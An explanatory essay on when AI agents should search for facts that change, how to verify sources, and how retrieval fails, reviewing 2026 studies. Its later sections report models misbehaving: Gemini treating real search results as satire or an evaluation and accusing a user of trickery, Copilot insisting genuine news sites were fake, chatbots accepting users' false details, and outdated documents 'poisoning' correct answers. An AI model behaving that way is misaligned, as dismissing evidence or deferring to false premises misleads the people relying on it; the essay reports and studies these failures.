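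The best general models did well at identifying questions whose answers change over time. On a score where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.637, Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.875 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.807. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 0.906. Asking a model directly worked better than measuring its uncertainty, which correlated only weakly (between 0.17 and 0.35) with whether the answer changes. That weak correlation fits Elbadry and colleagues' finding that models are often confident in stale answers.

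The trained classifier's mistakes show that a question's wording doesn't always reveal whether its answer will change. It classified "How many works has Stephen King written?" as evergreen, but the answer would be fixed only if King were dead. It also misjudged superlatives in both directions, classifying the most popular social network as a fixed fact and the oldest currency as a changing one. It wrongly flagged stable answers as changing twice as often as it made the opposite mistake. Flagging a stable answer is the safer mistake because it leads to an unnecessary search, whereas missing a change can leave an outdated fact in the answer.

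To use the survival formula, however, an agent needs at least a rough idea of how soon a fact will change, which a yes-or-no label doesn't provide. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) counts a question as time-sensitive if it has a verifiable answer that can change over time. By that test, the capital of France could qualify alongside a share price.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, March 2026) tests finer judgements of how long an answer stays true. It defines 12 classes by the expected time until an answer changes, from within an hour to never. Its dataset, RecencyQA, applies these classes to 4,031 questions, some from earlier datasets such as FreshQA and others written by a language model. It labels 1,121 of the questions non-stationary, meaning that the rate of change depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours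 during the Games but doesn't change between them.

Six open models had to choose a class from the question alone. Gemma 3 27B did best, scoring 52% after seeing a few examples, or 79% when neighbouring classes also counted as correct. But confusing neighbouring classes, such as "within a year" and "within a few years", can matter. After ten months, a fact that lasts 12 months on average has a 0.43 chance of still being true, compared with 0.81 for one that lasts 48 months on average.

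The 52% partly reflects the quality of the labels, which came from another model, Llama 3.3 70B. When human annotators classified 240 of the questions, their majority choice matched the dataset's label 76% of the time. If Llama classified a question inconsistently over 13 attempts, the researchers either discarded it or labeled it non-stationary, so some non-stationary labels may reflect only Llama's uncertainty.

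Even so, Gemma apparently tended to keep the same answer when the circumstances changed. The researchers gave it non-stationary questions with two different descriptions of the circumstances, each calling for a different class. It chose correctly 47% of the time with one description and 45% with the other. It got both right only 15% of the time, compared with about 21% if the two results were unrelated.

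Models can therefore usually tell from the wording whether an answer changes, but they are much less reliable at judging how soon. The strongest models of 2026 are well ahead of the six in RecencyQA and may do better. But no model can tell from the wording whether Stephen King is alive, how far a governor is into a term, or whether an election has taken place since the model's information was current. The agent has to work these out from today's date and what it remembers about the person or office, some of which may also be out of date.

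## Deciding which facts to look up

Every search takes time and money, and some searches make the answer worse, so an agent has to decide which facts to look up. The decision depends on how likely a fact is to have changed and how much a mistake would matter.

### The cost of a check and the cost of a mistake

An agent should look a fact up when the fall in the chance of error, multiplied by the harm an error would do, exceeds the cost of the check:

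(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*

Here *p*₀ is the chance that the remembered answer is wrong, and *p*₁ is the chance that the answer is still wrong after the check. *H* is the harm of a wrong answer and *C* is the cost of the check, both measured in money.

Suppose an agent remembers who was mayor of a city ten months ago. By the survival formula, there is a 19% chance that the mayor has left office since then. A search can return an old page, so assume the agent would still be wrong 3% of the time after checking. The check costs 12 cents: 2 cents in fees and 10 cents for fifteen seconds of the user's time, valued at $24 an hour. These figures are invented to show how the rule works.

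If the name is going on printed invitations that would cost $50 to replace, checking it saves $8 on average (0.16 × $50), so the agent should search. If the user is just curious and a wrong name would do 10 cents of harm, checking saves 1.6 cents on average and isn't worth it. Checking breaks even when a wrong name would do 75 cents of harm.

A subscription price remembered from ten months ago has about a 0.81 chance of being wrong, so checking it is worthwhile once a mistake would cost more than about 15 cents. For the capital of France, a search may raise the chance of error. If so, the left side of the formula is negative, and higher stakes don't make the search worthwhile. If much depended on the answer, the agent would need a more reliable check, such as an official record.

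Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, set out a general version of the rule for any tool a model can use. They score a model's answer to a question *x* from 0 to 1, once without the tool and once with it, and define the tool's utility as the difference:

Δ(*x*) = *s*_tool(*x*) − *s*_alone(*x*)

A call is worthwhile when this gain exceeds the call's cost. If the budget allows only *K* calls, the agent should use them on the *K* questions with the largest positive gains. Wu and colleagues also note that a tool cannot improve an answer by more than the answer falls short of perfect. In the mayor example, no check can lower the chance of error by more than 0.19. So if a mistake would cost less than 63 cents, the agent can skip the check without estimating how good the search would be.

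The harm from a wrong answer is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. "Who is the mayor?" reads the same whether or not the user is about to print invitations. The developer also pays the search fees, but the user suffers from the mistake. Wu and colleagues report web-search costs of $0.94 and $5.80 for GPT-5.5 over a set of 500 questions. It searched for about a third of them, so each search cost a few cents at most. But a developer with many users has a reason to save those cents, and one that counts only its own costs will make its product search too rarely.

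### Why confidence is a poor guide

An agent's own confidence can overestimate *p*₀, because it depends on the model's training and later events cannot lower it. An agent that searches only when it is unsure may therefore answer from memory with a fact that has since changed. A model that is 99% sure who was mayor ten months ago should be only about 80% sure who is mayor now.

A model's confidence can mislead even about changes that its training data covers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which a model could be shown to know the newer fact but gave the older one by default. Altering the model's internal activity at a single layer reversed the outdated answer in 72% to 85% of cases. In these cases, the model's preference for the older fact was not evidence that the fact was still true.

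Developers who can read a model's internal activity can also use it to decide when the model should search. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from that activity whether a model would answer poorly without help. When the classifier controlled searching, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B searched for 72% of questions and scored 0.76, the same as when it searched for all of them. When the model itself chose whether to search, it searched for 30% and scored 0.72.

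But that classifier learned from good and bad answers, and Elbadry and colleagues found that probes trained this way barely beat guessing at detecting facts that have changed. They tested their own probe by giving two models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. Across the pairs they tested, the probe had at least a 97.5% chance of scoring the older model higher. An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't access the model's internal activity, so it has to judge from the kind of fact and the age of its information.

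### The instructions developers write

Developers usually list the situations in which a model must search, rather than giving it a formula. One list is in a copy of the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Under the label "search first", the prompt requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, even when it is confident of the answer. It names four kinds of fact that cannot come from training data: who holds a role, what something costs, whether a law still applies, and what is newest in a category. A later passage extends the requirement to questions that sound settled but use the present tense, such as whether a particular country is democratic.

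Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, reproduce the browsing instructions reported for three OpenAI models, which they took from a public collection and rearranged into a common format:

- o4-mini must browse whenever it is even remotely uncertain that its knowledge is current. It should err on the side of browsing too much. Even a request for a picture of the current president requires a search to find out who that is.
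- GPT-4.1-mini has a shorter list. It should search when a small mistake or outdated information would be costly, for example when the user needs the right version of a software library or the date of a team's next game.
- GPT-5.3-chat has the longest list, with nine kinds of trigger. They include prices, election results, government officeholders, and medical, legal and financial questions. It also has a list of cases where it should not search, such as greetings, creative writing and translating a text the user has supplied.

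All of these are copies that users extracted from the chatbots, so they may contain errors or be out of date. According to its *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It says it does not publish the versions it uses with web search on, so outsiders cannot compare the "search first" text with an official one.

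Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, highlights a new passage in the Opus 4.7 prompt that directs Claude to try a tool, such as search, before asking the user for missing information. He also notes that the earlier prompt stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, because Claude would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose knowledge runs to January 2026. Putting a fact in the prompt is sensible when many users rely on it, since the developer only has to check it once. But this works only for a handful of facts, and someone has to update the prompt when one of them changes.

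Most of these instructions are cruder than the cost-benefit rule because they use the kind of fact to estimate how likely a change is and give much less weight to what a mistake would cost. Taken literally, "search first" makes Claude spend 12 cents to spare a curious user 1.6 cents' worth of error. The wording reported for GPT-4.1-mini comes closest to the rule because it mentions the cost of a mistake. But models are bad at detecting when their memory is out of date, and the cruder instructions avoid that problem by requiring a search for every officeholder and price.

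### A study of four platforms

In September 2026, Amani and colleagues published a study of how often ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek search, which the chatbots' instructions alone don't show. The study used both real conversations and a controlled test.

The real conversations came from 613 users, 310 of them from ChatGPT and about 100 from each of the other platforms. They requested copies of their chat histories under European data protection law and donated 171,264 conversations. The share of prompts that led to a search rose over time on all four platforms. Travel, weather and shopping questions led to the most searches, while programming, mathematics and language questions led to few. ChatGPT searched less often for health questions than for travel questions, although a wrong medical answer can do far more harm. That may be reasonable, because many health questions have lasting answers,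 but it suggests that the decision to search depends more on how often a topic changes than on how much harm a mistake could do.

In these conversations, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its turns and Claude in under 3%. Different people asked different things, so these rates can't show which chatbot searches most readily. When the researchers gave the models identical prompts, Claude searched more often than ChatGPT.

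For that test, the researchers took the opening messages of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally led to a search. They sent the messages to one model from each company through its API, the interface that lets software use a model directly. An automated judge rated the factuality of each answer from 1 to 5. When a model searched, the researchers also had it answer the same prompt with search turned off.

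| Model | Prompts searched, of 1,000 | Factuality with search | Same prompts without search | Factuality on prompts it did not search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude searched nearly six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, but neither rate is known to be right. Even the 500 prompts that originally led to a search show only that ChatGPT searched at the time, not that a search was needed.

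To find out how much the instructions matter, the researchers swapped them between the three OpenAI models. The o4-mini model searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those from GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat rose only from 140 to 169 when it received o4-mini's instructions to err on the side of browsing. The differences between models were larger. Under the GPT-5.3-chat instructions, the three models searched on 140, 407 and 478 prompts. The model with the longest list of reasons to search also searched least, so a system prompt is a poor guide to how often a product will search.

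The swap involved only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't explain why Claude searched so much. The "search first" text probably doesn't explain it either. That text comes from a prompt for a different Claude model, and Anthropic says that updates to its app prompts don't apply to the API.

Search raised factuality by 0.5 to 0.7 points for three of the models and lowered it by 0.12 for Claude. Each model chose which prompts to search for, so we can't conclude from this that Claude uses search badly. GPT-5.3-chat may have picked the 140 where search would help most, while Claude's 825 must include many it could have answered well enough from memory. But searches that changed nothing would only bring the average gain closer to zero. Because Claude's average fell, searching must have made some of its answers less factual, at least in the judge's opinion. Its answers also became slightly more complete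 and slightly less relevant.

All four models scored highest on the prompts they did not search for, but this doesn't establish Amani and colleagues' conclusion that models are quite good at judging when they don't need search. The table has no scores for those prompts with search turned on, so we can't tell whether searching would have improved the scores. Those prompts may also have been easier. For creative requests, the judge was told to treat factuality as internal consistency, which a model can achieve without looking anything up.

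The judge is the study's weakest part. It was another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which received the question and the answer to be graded but no reference answer. It was supposed to consider whether information was up to date, but the researchers describe giving web search only to a separate judge that rated individual claims. A judge that relies on memory could mark a correct new price as an error and an old price as correct, which would make search look less useful than it is.

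Three of the researchers checked the judge on 30 answers. Its factuality score was within one point of their median score in 67% of cases, on a scale with only five values. The three people were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their reliability on factuality was only 0.005 on a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers note that this statistic can be low when people use a scale in consistently different ways. Even so, the check doesn't show that the judge can measure a difference as small as Claude's 0.12. The study's significance tests don't resolve this doubt, because they account for chance variation between prompts but not for bias in the judge. The search counts are much more trustworthy because they don't depend on the factuality judge.

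### Should an agent always search?

An agent that searched for every factual question would not have to estimate anything. Searching also makes answers much more accurate when facts have changed. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of their models. For example, Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal on 1 March. They asked models whether current and outdated statements about these facts were accurate. Turning search on raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points in all seven set-ups they tested. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly.

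Searching every time also avoids mistakes about when to search. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may not recognize that a question is time-sensitive if it doesn't mention time. Walters and colleagues cite a test by Sahil Kale in which four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it, so even the best missed about one in sixteen. Wu and colleagues compared four policies on 500 requests to describe people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. The table gives the factuality scores for four of their seven models, with the share of requests searched in brackets.

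| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

For all seven models, searching every time scored at least as well as letting the model decide when to search. But making the best choice in hindsight about whether to search scored higher still, with far fewer searches, because some searches made answers worse. When GPT-OSS-120B's own answer was already highly factual, searching lowered its quality in 32% of cases. When its own answer was poor or middling, searching improved it in 44%.

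GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from searching every time, but this is weak evidence that the strongest models hardly need search for facts such as prices or officeholders, because the requests weren't chosen for facts that had changed. The 0.94 is also too high a target. It comes from running each request with and without search and keeping the better score, and some of the differences between the two scores will be due to luck, either in the model's wording or in the automated scoring. Wu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound, which no agent could reach without knowing both results in advance.

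Search can also lead a model to answer a question that has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search when it no longer improves the result. They wrote or collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some lacked a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The right response was to abstain, for example by declining to answer or asking what the user meant.

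Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate of correct abstention fell for eight of the nine. Xie and colleagues report an average fall of 7 percentage points, but most of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell by 33 points. The average fall for the other eight was about 2.5 points. Search results stating that a question had no answer helped models abstain, so part of the problem is what the search finds.

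The extra searches also used more tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Xie and colleagues measured the tokens used per correct response, adding a fixed 500 for each search, and found that the average doubled from 382 to 765. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 rounds of searches, accuracy rose sharply with the first round and stopped improving after about seven, while the tokens per correct response kept rising. This measure counts every mistake as equally bad, so it cannot show that doubling the tokens would be worthwhile for the printed invitations but not for the curious user.

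The findings on unanswerable questions also apply less well to recent events. Xie and colleagues mainly used a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025, and their question about the 2030 World Cup will have an answer once someone wins it. When users asked about the capture of Maduro, it would have been a mistake to skip the search on the assumption that the premise was false. Before an agent treats a question as unanswerable, it should compare the date of the supposed event with today's date and the date of its own information. If the event could have happened since that information was last updated, the agent should search. If the question leaves out a detail that no web page could supply, the agent should ask the user.

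The evidence supports searching by default for facts that change often, and skipping the search only when a mistake would clearly do little harm. The "search first" list is a reasonable approximation for roles, prices, laws and new products, because they are likely to have changed and a single search takes little effort. Searching for every factual question about the present would add delay, and would occasionally introduce errors where memory is already reliable. An agent should also stop once it has an adequate source, since most of the benefit came from the first search.

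## What counts as checking a fact

A claim is verified if an authoritative and current source supports it and the agent opened that source during the task. A source is authoritative if it comes from whoever sets the fact or knows it first-hand. It is current if what it states still applies at the time the question is about, which can be true of a page from 2015 and false of one from last week. If the agent could have checked a claim this way and didn't, the claim is unverified, however likely it is to be true.

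### What falls short of a check

Searching is only the first step in checking a fact, and links beneath an answer show little more than that a search took place. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day news. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro gave at least one link in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Across the six chatbots, there was no significant correlation between linking and accuracy, although six is too few to rule one out. A correct answer is also weak evidence that a chatbot checked the fact. With search switched off, the chatbots still got 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian questions right, from memory or by inference from the five answer options.

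Reading the excerpt on a search results page is not enough to check a fact, because the excerpt is only a sentence or two and may leave out the date, the country or a word such as "proposed". An agent that reads "the fee rises to £30" in an excerpt can't tell whether the rise has happened, is due next year or never went ahead.

Asking the model again draws on the same memory. Differing answers show that the memory is unreliable, but matching answers are little evidence that it is right, because Elbadry and colleagues found that models are often confident in outdated answers. Asking a second model is only slightly better, since its developer probably trained it on many of the same web pages.

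Several pages count as several sources only if their writers found the fact independently. Suppose each page has a 10% chance of giving the wrong price. If three writers found the price independently, the chance that all three pages are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the third, that chance is 10%, the same as for a single page. Signs of copying include identical wording, shared mistakes, and links that all lead back to one article.

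### The steps of a check

1. Restate the claim with its entity, place and time. "What is the lead limit?" might become "What is the limit today for lead in the blood of factory workers in the European Union?"
2. Settle which person, company or product the name refers to. An identifier that doesn't change, such as a company's registration number or a person's date of birth, is safer than a name.
3. Find the body that sets the fact. Its own page or record is the primary source, such as a seller's price page or an official gazette.
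4. Open the page and read the passage in context, including any footnotes.
5. Read three dates separately: when the body published the page, when it last revised it, and when the fact takes effect.
6. Look for a later change, for example by searching for the fact together with "repealed", "replaced" or "resigned".
7. If sources conflict, prefer the one with more authority over the fact. Between sources of equal authority, prefer the one that applies at the time in question. Do not count pages.
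8. Record what the page stated, where it was, what dates it gave and when the agent opened it.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. In the news audit, chatbots confused the date of an event with the date of the article about it, and the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it.

The third step doesn't always have an answer. No one decides an earthquake's death toll, so the best source is whoever is counting the deaths. A company's website is authoritative on what its product costs, but not on whether the product is the cheapest on the market. Official pages also go out of date, so the sixth step applies even to a primary source.

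An agent can get a fact right without following the full procedure. Every question in the audit came from a BBC article, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% of them correctly from other sources, without ever linking to the BBC. The BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its pages, so some agents may be unable to open the original. In that case, a careful second-hand report is worth using, but the agent should record it as second-hand.

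### An example: who runs Hewlett-Packard?

Suppose a user asks an agent who runs Hewlett-Packard. In November 2015, that company changed its name to HP Inc., kept the business that makes computers and printers, and spun off the part that sells servers and services to businesses as Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A model trained on text from before 2026 would probably answer Enrique Lores, who became chief executive of HP Inc. in 2019. But Lores, the man in Walters and colleagues' example, took over PayPal on 1 March 2026.

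The agent first has to work out which company the user means. If the conversation is about a printer, the user means HP Inc. If the conversation doesn't make this clear, the agent can check both companies and give both answers.

Each company determines this fact by appointing its chief executive. Both companies are listed in the United States, so they normally have four business days to report a change of chief executive to the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC files each company's reports under a number that stays the same when the company changes its name. HP Inc. therefore kept its number when its name changed, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise has its own, so an agent that searches by number can't mix the two up.

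A news story about PayPal's appointment of Lores gives the day he starts there, but it may not give the day he left HP or his successor's name, so the agent needs HP's own report. That report has a filing date and an effective date, which can be weeks apart. Boards often appoint an interim chief executive after a sudden departure, so the agent should also look for a later report that names a permanent one.

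By this point the agent will have found many pages that name Lores as the head of HP. Some will have recent dates only because a site copied an old profile or changed its layout. One report from the company is better evidence than all of these pages together, because the people who wrote them had no part in the appointment and may not have checked since. The agent's record should give the company's full name, the new chief executive, the date the appointment took effect, the source report and the time the agent opened it.

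### When an agent answers from a substitute page

The news audit shows what happens when an agent stops at a page on roughly the right subject. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on each of six BBC news services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). All six chatbots answered the questions with search turned on, and their accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most people don't give a chatbot five options to choose from, so the researchers also ran one day's questions without them. Accuracy on those questions fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

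Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot found little or nothing relevant | 581 | 38.8% |
| It answered from a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Its answer was malformed | 137 | 9.2% |
| It overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| It attached the fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 67 | 4.5% |
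| It misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| It confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| It dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

These shares are approximate, because all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues also suspect that the count for dates is too low, since the substitute-source errors often involve confusion about dates.

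One of those errors concerned the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language shipping site that gave 10–12%. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, chatbots in such cases gave little or no indication that they had switched sources. Accuracy on the Hindi questions was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% on questions from the other five services. Chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more often than any other site when answering Hindi questions.

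The audit doesn't establish that 7% is the true figure. It counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the BBC article, so some of the 490 errors may be reasonable answers from sources that counted differently. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have ranked English pages higher in the results. Either way, not mentioning the switch is a failure, because users need an attribution such as "10%, according to a shipping industry site" to see why the figure differs from the one in the news.

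### When an outdated page replaces a right answer

Retrieval can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, where an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had required courts for forty years to defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws.

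The researchers first asked each model a question without any documents. If it gave the current answer, they asked again with one outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is the share of these initially right answers that became wrong:

*P* = (answers that the outdated document made wrong) / (answers that were right without it)

*P* was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model when a plain header gave the document's year. It rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. With that instruction, *P* ranged across four open models from 17% for some software questions to 91% for some medical ones. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The open models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time.

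The higher figures are partly due to the models following the prompt's instructions, so 30% and 37% are better estimates of how often a stray old page misleads a model. Even those come from an artificial setting, where the document was a single line and the model could not look for anything newer. But developers of search systems often tell models to rely on the retrieved documents, and these results suggest that this instruction is harmful unless something else has already removed the outdated ones.

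A further experiment tested whether models can use dates to recognize that a document no longer applies. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, placing it before or after the reversal. They measured the gap:

*G* = *R*(valid) − *R*(superseded)

Here *R* is how often the model gives the old answer. The gap would be 1 for a model that always gave the old answer while the document still applied and never afterwards, and 0 for a model that ignored the dates. When the prompt gave only the two dates, the gaps were small. When it also stated when the document had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less.

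An agent should therefore note when a statement stopped applying, not just the date on the page. "*Chevron* applied until 28 June 2024" is more useful than "article from 2019". An old page rarely includes that end date, because its author didn't know what would happen later. The agent has to find it by looking for a later change, so it still needs the sixth step even if it reads the page's own dates carefully.

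Sorting search results by date helps a little. A ranking method that combined relevance with recency reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated pages to the top.

### Finding the right page or judging it

In the news audit, chatbots that found the right source nearly always read it correctly, so Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck. Hu, Singh and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026). They gave 13 models 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing sets. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with its built-in search. It answered 36.1% correctly with one outside search tool and 41.0% with another, both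 worse than with no search.

To find the cause of a failure, the researchers checked whether the search had returned the evidence needed to answer. They then had the model answer again from that evidence alone. If it succeeded, they had it answer once more with the other search results restored and any missing evidence added. If it now failed, the model could use the right evidence on its own but not among the other results. A failure could involve both the search and a problem after retrieval. Of the failures they reviewed for GPT-5.4, 88.9% involved a problem after retrieval and 27.8% a problem with the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The samples are small. The percentages and significance tests suggest about 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini.

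The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Few pages answer a question about one detail in an article published that morning, so the difficulty is finding one. When the question is about a record that changes every year, a search finds many pages, most of them old, and the model has to choose the right one. Some of the disagreement may also come from labeling the same error differently. If a search returns both the right page and a similar one, and the model answers from the similar one, that could be a substitute source under the audit's labels but a failure after retrieval under Hu and colleagues' labels.

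Many of the hardest questions came from SealQA, where each question was rewritten until leading models failed on it. The best score on the 64 SealQA questions was 56.2%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. This design produces low scores, so they are better evidence of where models fail than of how often they fail in ordinary use.

An agent can't reliably check a fact by choosing the newest page. Hu and colleagues examined two tests: HoH, which measures how outdated information affects retrieval, and LongSeal, from the SealQA team. In both, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so a model could succeed by always trusting the latest date. They therefore built a test with other kinds of misleading pages. Some were newer but answered a slightly different question, such as one about a single country instead of the world. Others were old pages with a new date, or copies of the right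 page with a false name inserted.

| Documents given to GPT-5.4 mini | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right evidence only | 70.8% |
| Right evidence and outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a different question added | 55.6% |
| Redated and falsified pages also added, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The model handled pages that were merely old fairly well. It did much worse when it could not safely rely on recency, and worse still without the web addresses. But the addresses were an unusually strong clue, because the researchers gave the false pages names such as "totally-real-news.info". Real sites that republish old material rarely have such revealing names.

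The researchers also tried three ways to improve accuracy. Having a model judge each document for relevance and reliability before answering raised accuracy on the fourth row from 43.1% to 57.6%, but lowered it slightly when the misleading pages were only old or off the question. Ranking the documents by relevance and date did not help. The third method, which resembles the last steps of a check, did not help either. The model listed each document's answer, date and source and then compared them, which raised accuracy on the third row by about one point but lowered it on the fourth by nearly eight.

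That result is evidence against checking a fact only by comparing search results. The model in this test had a fixed set of documents and could not consult the body that set the fact. An agent usually can, and one official page would settle many of the conflicts that remain after comparing dates and sources in a table. No experiment described here has tested the full eight steps, so the case for them is based on the failures they are meant to prevent.

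### When a model rejects the news

A model may also find sound new evidence and reject it. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data went up only to 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it could search.

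Search did not always resolve the doubt. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in the reasoning shown to the user, it described the search results, dated 2026, as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". When asked other questions about current events, it also treated the results as fiction or part of a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the same problem, with the model editing a newsletter writer's nonfiction about 2025 as a fictional scenario. The final answers in the first post were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem there was wasted effort. But an agent that treats real news as fiction could still easily leave it out of an answer.

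Microsoft's Copilot apparently went further. In *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Coleman (2026) reports that the chatbot still called the capture fake news four months later. When he gave it links and screenshots from the *New York Times* and the Department of Defense, it insisted that the sites were not real. It also denied that the department was now called the Department of War. That denial was partly right, because the executive order of September 2025 made the new name a secondary title and left the legal name unchanged. A careful restatement of the claim would have separated the name the department uses from its legal name. Coleman's post is one user's account, and neither it nor the reports about Gemini show how common such refusals are.

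Experiments suggest that models usually accept a document's claims too readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions about fairly stable facts, such as who directed a film, and put a false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models first gave their own answer and were then shown the same sentence as a new source that disagreed. Models repeated the false answer least often when the subject was famous. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate was 84.6% for obscure subjects and 53.8% for well-known ones.

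Resistance was useful in this experiment because the sentences were false, but it would be a fault if the fact had changed. Famous officeholders are the kind of subject on which a model resists most, so an agent should search before it commits to an answer from memory.

Facts that change may be especially hard to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's tendency to change was the strongest and most consistent sign that a document would fail to change a model's answer, ahead of the subject's popularity. Jeripity Venkata found that how often people had edited a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference. But his questions were mostly about books and films, where an edit seldom means that a fact has changed, so the two results are compatible.

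Telling a model today's date may not be enough to make it accept search results, since the date barely changes the year that the model's verb tenses imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that further training on text with shifted years did little better, and the implied year matched the target in only one of eight models. They did not test whether models accept search results, so a link with Gemini's behaviour is a guess. A commenter on the February blog post proposed the more direct remedy of teaching models in training that search results will often be surprising, as the news would be to someone who had spent months in a cave.

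An agent's memory cannot rule out more recent events, so the agent should respond to a surprising report by opening the source. Suppose an event like Maduro's capture has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given month, and a report on a major newspaper's own website is 10,000 times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it didn't. After the agent opens that report, the chance that the event happened is about 91%. These figures are invented, but they show how one report can outweigh a very strong expectation that the event didn't happen. A second report would raise the chance further only if it came from a newspaper's own reporters and wasn't copied from the first. A user's screenshot deserves less weight because anyone can fake one, so the agent should open the newspaper's site instead of arguing about the picture.

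Users also get things wrong, and models often go along with them. In another part of the news audit, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each question and added "insufficient information" as a sixth option. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false detail 64% of the time. Noticing the error did not guarantee a right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false details but got only 46% of the questions right, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and got 70% right. The researchers tested only 100 questions per model, all in English and each with a deliberate error, so these rates don't carry over to everyday use.

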